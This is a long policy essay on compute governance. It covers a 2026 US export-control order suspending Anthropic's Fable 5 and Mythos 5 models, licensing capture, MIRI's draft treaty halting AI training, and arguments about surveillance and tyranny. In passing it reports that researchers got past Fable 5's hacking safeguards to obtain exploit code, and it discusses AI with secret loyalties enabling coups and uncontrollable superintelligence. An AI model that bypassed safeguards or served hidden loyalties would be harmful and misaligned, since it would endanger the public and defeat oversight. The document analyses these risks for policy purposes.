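On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Gizmodo reports that it had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody that evening, as Kahn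 (2026) reported in Fortune.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives the government's side, from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks considered the bypass serious and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

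The legal basis was thin. The letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for applying them to every foreigner. The department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's answers, never its weights or code. Rozenshtein, however, thought the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology.

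The letter to Anthropic also received little review. Officials normally send licence applications to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not have to (S&P Global (2026)). It was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China. Export-control decisions are already exempt from public comment and ordinary judicial review, according to the text on FindLaw, and the Chip Security Act would borrow the exemption from judicial review.

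Legion LegalTech, a software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. On 26 June, the department let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, which gave the department lasting influence over Anthropic's future models as well as the two covered by the order.

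| Test | The order of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reach | Covered one company and two models and left personal computers alone, but cut off every user |
| Knowledge | Told officials little about users, though a lasting rule based on nationality would require identity checks |
| Command | Very strong, with less than ninety minutes to comply |
| Legal restraint | Weak: a private letter, disputed authority and limited judicial review |
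| Division of power | Weak: one department judged the risk, gave the order and negotiated its end |
| Expiry | Weak: the department chose when to lift the controls and can bring them back |

The order restricted access to models, but the same bureau can use the same kind of letter to stop a chip sale, probably more easily. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as there are for chips.

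### Favours and punishments

Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the Secretary of Defense celebrated the order.

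But the evidence of punishment is circumstantial. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and Kessler said the department had acted on its own assessment of the risk. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

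Whatever the motive, an official who wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter. Companies will also remember it. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. With this threat behind it, the voluntary scheme is close to a licensing requirement, though Congress never passed one.

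Richard Nixon's motives are much clearer because he recorded himself. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, he told his aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" when its television licences came up for renewal. Several groups, some with links to Nixon, then challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both, but defending them cost it more than a million dollars.

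Nixon's threat relied on the licences expiring. A compute law that made developers reapply every year would give officials similar leverage. A safer law would let a licence last as long as the developer follows published rules, and set an end date for the regulator's power.

### Licences that protect incumbents

Companies can also use a licensing office to their advantage. From 1938, American airlines needed approval from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services, and granted none. Established airlines argued at its hearings that a newcomer would take their passengers, while the passengers who would have paid less seldom had anyone to speak for them. Within California, where the board did not control fares, tickets cost about half as much as on comparable routes elsewhere.

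An AI regulator would depend on the leading developers even more, because they employ many of the people who understand the models. These developers could suggest safety requirements that are reasonable but take a department of two hundred people to meet. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts small firms, but a growing firm reaches it just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Lists of trusted partners have a similar effect, since the organisations on them can use a new model weeks before their competitors.

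Reporting rules are less open to this kind of capture than licences. A regulator that can only ask for information cannot refuse a newcomer approval, though it can still burden newcomers with excessive paperwork.

### Compute and coups

Coups usually need many people to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but many carried out their orders half-heartedly. Within hours, 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to citizens who resisted and to the passivity of soldiers and police.

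Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, removing the protection that comes from their ability to refuse. They are most worried about a few people having exclusive access to such systems or building secret loyalties into them.

Control over compute could provide that exclusive access. Suppose a president declares an emergency and suspends every large training run except one in a government laboratory. The order covers perhaps twenty buildings, but within a year the opposition, the courts and private companies have no comparable AI to help them find hidden instructions in the government's AI or resist its cyberattacks. Sastry and colleagues discuss the option of a joint AI project run by several countries. This would also concentrate development, but a single leader would find it harder to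 capture.

This danger is speculative, because nobody has attempted such a coup and today's AI could not replace an army. Monitoring compute could also help prevent one, because a plotter inside a government or company would need a large cluster, and independent inspectors might notice an undeclared training run. But inspectors could do this only if the rules applied to government clusters, which secrecy laws would probably exempt.

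### If nobody regulates the clusters

Supporters of compute governance reply that power over AI is already concentrated, and that if the state stays out, the few companies that own the largest clusters decide what to build and whom to serve. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders can usually question or warn a leading laboratory but not stop it. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Few newcomers could afford to compete on that scale.

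Private owners of computing capacity sometimes cut off customers. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, with about a day's notice. Amazon said that Parler had failed to remove violent threats, and a judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service.

Parler was back online with another host about a month later. Customers can often leave a supplier that treats them badly, but if the government refuses a company a licence, the company cannot apply to another government instead. This advantage of private control shrinks as the number of suppliers falls. If two companies owned nearly all the large clusters, their refusal could be as final as the state's, and voters could not remove them.

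The objection is a good reason to regulate these companies, but it does not justify letting an official choose freely among them. Compulsory reports and independent audits would make the companies less secretive without letting anyone choose which one succeeds. The power to stop training runs is much more dangerous, so it needs much stronger restraints.

### Five guardrails and the institutions behind them

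Sastry and colleagues count "centralization and concentration of power" among the risks of compute governance and recommend five guardrails:

1. Exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing.
2. Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
3. Use controls on compute only for risks that justify acting before any harm has happened.
4. Periodically reconsider which technologies to control.
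5. Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

The first two mainly protect ordinary users, so an office could respect both and still give every licence to the president's friends. The third makes it harder for officials to use pretexts, because they have to explain why fines or lawsuits after the event would not be enough. All five depend on institutions with a mixed record of making officials comply.

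Statutory limits are the most direct protection against favouritism and capture, especially if they require the office to treat all developers above a threshold alike. But they gave little protection in June 2026, when officials used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreigner.

Judicial review protects companies from punishment, but it is often too slow for AI. Fable was available again eight days after Legion sued. In October, eight months after the Pentagon designated it a supply risk, Anthropic was still asking an appeals court to reconsider a ruling in the government's favor (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A compute law could make emergency orders expire after a week unless a judge confirms them.

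An inspector general investigates misconduct inside a government department, so one could look into favouritism or overly close relations with industry. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

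Employees are also well placed to notice a secret training run or a licence granted as a favour to a friend. Whistleblower protection therefore helps against both coups and regulatory capture, but it can fail when the information is classified. Thomas Drake of the National Security Agency complained about a surveillance programme to congressional staff and the Pentagon's inspector general, and later spoke to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

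A yearly review can correct a threshold that shuts out newcomers or a quota that treats a country unfairly, but it achieves little if officials can delay acting on the result, as the European Commission has so far done with its 10^25 FLOP threshold.

An expiry date limits how long any abuse can last. In 1978, Congress passed a law that opened the airline market and set a date for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed at the end of 1984. But when the main export control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls going under a declared emergency for 17 years, until Congress passed a new law without an end date. An expiry clause in a compute law should therefore also forbid the president to continue the same controls under another statute.

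Sharing control between institutions makes it harder for one leader to monopolise AI, and sharing it between countries limits any one country's dominance. The four departments that normally review export licences provide a weak form of shared control, since all of them answer to the president, and even that was missing in June. A stronger form would require approval from a court or legislative committee, or from independent keyholders if the control was a remote switch.

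Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a simpler start, in which everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI publicly answers three questions: who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer needs a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested.

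The June order would score quite well by those standards. It had Lutnick's signature and a date, and it stopped both models within hours. Lutnick had the power to refuse Anthropic, but it is much less clear who could have overruled him. The paper's proposal for written decision records would help more here. Before acting, an organisation would record the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said. A supervisor would see the full record and the public would see a summary. The organisation could keep a record's contents secret, but not the fact that it exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a record changes nothing unless it can lead to consequences.

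Congress could require something similar for is-informed letters. Within a few days of sending one, the department would have to disclose that it had done so, who had approved the letter and whether another department had objected. The technical details could stay secret.

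## The strictest proposals for worldwide limits on AI training

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would stop the development of more capable AI worldwide, perhaps for decades. It would give the American and Chinese governments a veto over large computing jobs in every member country. The researchers define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want nobody to build it until someone can do so safely. They acknowledged that neither government was yet worried enough to sign.

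Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its technical limits are nearly the same, but it would share power among more countries.

### What the agreement would ban

The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would reach that limit in about seven hours. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more compute than that. The agreement would also cap further training of models that existed before it at 10^23 FLOP for each model. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can tell in advance what a new model will be able to do, and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

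Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. A developer would show all its code and training data to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then check that the run used only methods on an official whitelist, and both would have to approve it in writing. The agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Anyone could do smaller runs without telling the agency.

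The other main limit is on hardware. Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but think those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

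Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and repeat declared jobs to check the results. The chips might also contain switches that the American and Chinese governments could use together to disable them. Owners would have to turn off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. The agency would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the two governments could cap how many AI chips the world makes each year.

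The draft would cover far more than the few hundred buildings that other defenders of compute governance have in mind. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips would exceed the limit. The draft also lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster, presumably including those used to forecast the weather.

### A gamer, a university and an AI researcher

As written, the thresholds exclude most household use, which MIRI's *Summary* says is the intent. Someone with a gaming computer could keep using it as before and run any model whose weights are already public. An RTX 5090 graphics card has about a fifth of an H100's peak speed, so a person would need 76 of them in one place before the cluster rule applied. One card would take about four years to reach 10^22 FLOP.

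The draft's rules on sales are written less carefully. Its definition of an AI chip includes GPUs, and countries would have to give the agency 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips" and wait for its approval. Read literally, that might cover the sale of a used graphics card. The commentary mentions monitoring only sales above one H100-equivalent, so the draft probably isn't meant to reach that far. But a definition can be applied to cases nobody meant it to cover, as happened in the chemical weapons prosecution of Carol Anne Bond.

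A well-funded university laboratory has about 16 H100s, according to MIRI. Such a laboratory could keep its chips and train small models freely. It could probably also train a larger model for medical diagnosis, because the agency could make exceptions for specialised uses. But a laboratory in Brazil would need written permission from both the US and Chinese governments to train a general language model on its 16 chips for more than about a week.

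AI researchers could apply existing methods to drug discovery or robotics, but they could not work on or publish much cheaper ways to train general-purpose models.

### Limits on what people study and publish

The agreement would restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training models across scattered chips, and improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. The agency would classify each line of research as either banned or controlled, meaning that officials would monitor it. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, publishing or teaching banned research. The article on research does not say whether a lecturer could still teach a banned method that is already in textbooks. The restrictions might later extend to other routes to AI, such as connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, which would affect some neuroscientists.

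Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They consider it necessary here because better methods would otherwise defeat the limits on hardware. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a cluster limit equal to 76 gaming cards would have to fall to a single card within about four years to give the same protection:

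ln(76) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 3.9 years

They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and say it would be morally undesirable anyway. They also worry about new kinds of AI that might need far less compute, and about sudden advances like the transformer, which alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

Home computers therefore stay outside the agreement only because of the research ban, which would have to be extremely effective to keep them out for good. If secret work and accidental discoveries still reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 a year, one gaming card would match a cluster at the original limit after about 24 years. The agreement is meant to allow the halt to continue for decades.

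To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or in neighbouring fields, and track where they work. An engineer in either country might have to explain her work to an official from the other. Officials could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Interviewing everyone once a year would require 20 interviews every working day for the first group and 280 for the second.

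The draft contains some safeguards. It restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify, and it encourages work on specific applications. A researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. Penalties would have to be proportionate, and reports would have to keep sensitive information confidential where possible. Researchers could ask the agency whether a topic was restricted, or ask it to change what was restricted. The paper also suggests that governments find other work for people who lose their jobs, as an international programme did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

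These safeguards depend heavily on officials' goodwill. The office that defines restricted research would also interpret the definition, and in an urgent case the agency's head could change the definition, with immediate effect, for thirty days. The draft gives researchers no right to a hearing or an appeal. The commentary says that penalties "may need to be severe", and a footnote suggests that countries explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher's own legal paper with Mark calls mandatory secrecy for research a classic prior restraint. American courts would probably resist many of these measures, but a researcher in China would have much less protection.

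The research limits are the part of the agreement closest to totalitarian control, because officials would need to know what individuals are working on and could forbid them to discuss it. But the limits would cover only AI, the chips it runs on and perhaps some neighbouring fields, and would not affect most of private life. A treaty lasting two or three years could probably omit the research limits, since the hardware limit would not yet have to cover individual gaming cards. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but fear that making superintelligence safe will take longer.

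### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement and decide by consensus. This would divide power between the two governments, since neither could use the agency against the other's companies. It would protect other countries much less. They could recommend amendments and attend a review every three years, but only the council could adopt a change.

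Members could demand an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Either could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft relies on the two countries' spies to make up for this, and the agency would have to give both governments everything it learned.

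That includes information about training data, which may contain medical or banking records. Inspectors would see the data under supervision and could not take copies away, but they would still learn much more than an authority that only counts computing operations. Whistleblowers are the only individuals who get extensive rights under the draft, including protection from retaliation and asylum for their families.

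Yudkowsky and Soares's draft does better on several of these points. Its council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and most decisions need only a majority, so no country could veto an inspection of itself. A developer could start training a model if the agency did not answer its request within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline repeatedly. The agency would also keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China so much control because the two countries might well refuse to join on terms like these.

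The MIRI agreement has no expiry date, although emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. Some critics object that the agreement has no exit plan, while others reply that the council can loosen the limits at any time. But both governments would have to agree to loosen them, so either could keep the whole world under the restrictions after the other had decided they were unnecessary.

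A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over to the council's control. A government elected on a promise to leave the agreement would therefore have to give up its AI chips to keep that promise. By contrast, a country can withdraw from the NPT without surrendering its reactors.

### Force against countries that refuse

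The most common objection to a worldwide ban is that someone would have to police countries that never agreed to it. Yudkowsky said so in a 2023 essay for Time, writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics accused him of advocating violence, and he replied that he meant lawful force by states, as a last resort.

The MIRI agreement lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a country that is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, whether or not it has signed. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The draft also treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. A country outside the agreement might therefore become a target for training a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less computation than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it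 released in 2024.

Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as sanctions before attacking. They would have to explain any attack publicly, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat was over. They could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block criticism of its own attacks. The draft justifies early strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article is about armed attacks, and it would be hard to describe a training run as one.

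Scher and colleagues reply that countries already use force in this way and that a treaty can at least set limits on it. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also think clearly stated consequences would deter countries from cheating. These precedents show that governments are willing to attack, but they are weak evidence that attacks would remain rare, accurate or limited.

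In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic would lose a lot of business in a halt. The MIRI agreement would bind China too, so Amodei's objection depends largely on whether inspectors could detect a secret Chinese project.

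In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher suggests that countries have less reason to cheat than they do with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear weapon helps the country that has it, while a superintelligence beyond human control would kill its makers too. That prospect would deter only governments that share MIRI's view of the danger. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would have a strong reason to build one, and its rivals would have a strong reason to strike.

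Scher and colleagues also answer the charge of authoritarianism. They concede that officials could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, and propose to limit this through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries. They argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That is a serious concern, but so far they only list possible safeguards for individuals.

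### Caps that leave more alone

Proposals with similar caps can regulate different numbers of people. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also set its limit at 10^24 FLOP but began regulating developers at 10^21. One gaming card could pass that lower threshold in about five months. The more recent *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits rather than a general ban. Above a compute threshold, a network of national safety institutes would audit models, security and company management, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

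Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, proposes much higher caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit training to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, and running a model to 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. If methods improved threefold a year, home computers would reach the capabilities his training cap forbids a little over six years later than those MIRI's forbids. His cap would also permit many models that MIRI considers too dangerous to train.

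In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate halt. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, had recently published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for such a slowdown at the international level. *Plan A* has countries coordinate before any of them adopts serious domestic rules.

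In August, the group suggested starting in the United States instead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four options and presents none as final. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models.

Another proposal would make companies spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. A company with 100,000 chips would have only 5,000 left for everything else, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months on those 5,000 instead of one month on all 100,000. A third proposal would let companies use AI for their own AI research only if the model had finished training some minimum time earlier, perhaps nine months.

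The group prefers a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. It suggests, for example, less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month, which would still allow each company a risk of about 11% over a year. Lifland and colleagues warn that this option is the most vulnerable to government malice or incompetence, because the assessments are subjective. An official who wanted to close a company could keep requesting assessments until one came out above the limit. A fixed share of compute is a cruder rule but much harder to manipulate.

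| Test | MIRI agreement | AI Futures Project's domestic options |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Clusters above 16 H100s, and researchers in several fields | Leading AI companies in the United States |
| Knowledge | Code, training data and what researchers are working on | How companies use their compute; published safety work |
| Command | Refusal of runs, shutdown of chips, force against other countries | A pause, or limits on how companies use compute and AI |
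| Legal restraint | Limits on inspectors, but no appeal for individuals | American courts, unless Congress restricts them |
| Division of power | American and Chinese vetoes | Outside auditors and assessors, with limits set by government |
| Expiry | None; reviews every three years | The pause is temporary; other limits could change |

The domestic options would restrict much less, and one of them requires companies to publish research where MIRI would forbid it. But they do not bind other countries. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less advanced models to copy or steal from. That might delay Chinese developers but would not stop them.

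Other proposals from November 2026 also focus on the companies. California's expert group recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, governments have less reason to monitor individual scientists.

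Binding federal rules will be hard to pass. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation, and that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore look for measures worth taking even if automated AI research proves less dangerous than feared. One of their five criteria is to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They want Congress to require reports on risk management and serious incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. They would let companies decide how much of the science behind their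 models to publish.

By those criteria, the MIRI agreement would be a poor choice for a government that is unsure about the danger, since it would impose enormous burdens even if the danger never appeared. The institute's recommendations carry the opposite risk. If the danger does appear, a government that has only collected reports may have to hurriedly create powers to stop training, when legislators are least likely to insist on appeals and expiry dates.

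## Whether the danger of catastrophe justifies the loss of liberty

The best-known argument for sweeping powers is about technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

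Real nuclear weapons need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In Bostrom's main hypothetical example, anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but the method would eventually become known. Bostrom thinks we avoided this situation by luck.

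His argument has five steps:

1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain a capability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. "Devastation" means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade.
2. Under present conditions, a few people would use such a capability even at great cost to themselves. States cannot reliably stop them in advance, or reliably cooperate when their own vital interests are at stake.
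3. Milder measures are not dependable enough. Scientists will rediscover secrets, the materials may be everywhere, and punishment doesn't deter everyone.
4. Only extremely effective policing, together with strong global governance, would protect against most technologies of this kind.
5. These take years to build, and a discovery might give only days of warning, so governments need the capacity beforehand.

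Bostrom regards the first step as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone has to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, and AI examines the recordings as they come in. If something looks suspicious, an official can question the wearer through the tag or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other monitors watch the officials. Bostrom says the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A government that already had it could gain totalitarian control just by changing the rules.

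Bostrom recognises this danger and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism". It could help a dictator prevent rebellion or pressure people into conformity, and a world government under bad leaders might never allow an alternative. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, but doesn't know how well this would work. He deliberately says little about the drawbacks, and offers a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance without judging whether it outweighs the objections.

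### One person or a few large organisations

Much of the argument for watching everyone depends on the possibility that one person or a small group could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. If only the heads of 50 organisations had the means, and they were no more destructive than anyone else, the chance that any of them would do it would be about 1 in 20,000.

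Those 50 people might still cause a disaster for more ordinary reasons. Bostrom gives the example of a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to a less careful rival. He classes this with arms races, where a few powerful actors have incentives to take terrible risks. He considers cooperation between states essential for such dangers, and doubts that watching their citizens would help much. Such surveillance might even make conflicts between states worse.

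Milder measures also work better when the dangerous activity needs a large training cluster. AI chips are physical goods that a government can restrict, and a month-long training run gives some warning. The company training the model has money and staff to lose, so it is much easier to deter than someone who wants to die. Here the argument supports reporting and inspection at home and agreements abroad, but not the freedom tag. If the expansion argument is right and the same activity eventually needs only a home computer, Bostrom's steps about lone individuals will apply. They would apply sooner if someone published the weights of a model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus.

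A careful developer could also cause a catastrophe by accident. Surveillance of the public would not prevent that, and more caution by the developer would help only if less careful developers didn't follow.

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the world is becoming vulnerable in this way. In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has not seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with germs, bombs or hacking. He also worries that reasoning from extreme and unlikely scenarios leads to bad policy, just as unusual court cases lead to bad law. His demand for data is reasonable if the danger grows gradually, but Bostrom's black ball could arrive without such a trend.

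### Lasting tyranny as a catastrophe

In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan, another economist, argues that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, and that an eternity of it could be worse than extinction.

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but most did not last long. Caplan argues that they softened because new leaders knew that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He doubts that their policies made them collapse, since Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions starved. A government could cut itself off from freer countries, but then it would fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and no happier neighbours. The Cato Institute's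 *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that its subjects would also have nowhere to go.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admitted that this involved guesswork. In a 2008 Econlib post, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global dangers would end in totalitarianism.

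Caplan still thinks exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government. Totalitarian movements have often described their brutality as necessary during a transition, which then became permanent. Their governments were also bad at noticing some disasters, because officials were afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan accepts that a small risk of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, so his disagreement with supporters of strict controls is partly about how real the danger is.

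Supporters of national compute laws can use Caplan's own figures, since regulating twenty clusters in one country does not reduce the number of countries. His warning applies much better to the MIRI agreement, which would give two governments a veto over computing jobs in every member country. Even that veto would leave the members' other laws alone, at least at first. But Caplan expects powerful international agencies to grow. He argues that a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An agency that controlled AI might do the same if most of the economy came to depend on AI.

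In 2008 he assumed that modern communications would prevent the first country with a breakthrough in AI from keeping it to itself long enough to dominate the world. That assumption now looks less secure. Many people who want compute controls fear that a country or company could gain that kind of dominance. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says there is some chance that advanced AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon let powerful totalitarian states last indefinitely. Leaving AI unregulated may therefore also risk tyranny.

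### Resilience instead of restriction

Other opponents object to measures short of world government. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responded to a proposal for safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. He argues that licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI progress stalls, and most dangerous in the case it is meant for, where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. Licensing would then give a few companies full use of AI, while everyone else would get a narrow, filtered service. Ambitious people would try to steal the models or take over the companies and agencies that control them.

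Howard would regulate uses of AI instead. For example, anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments could secure equipment such as DNA printers. He favours publishing the most powerful models, because most people are well-meaning and could use them to find and counter threats.

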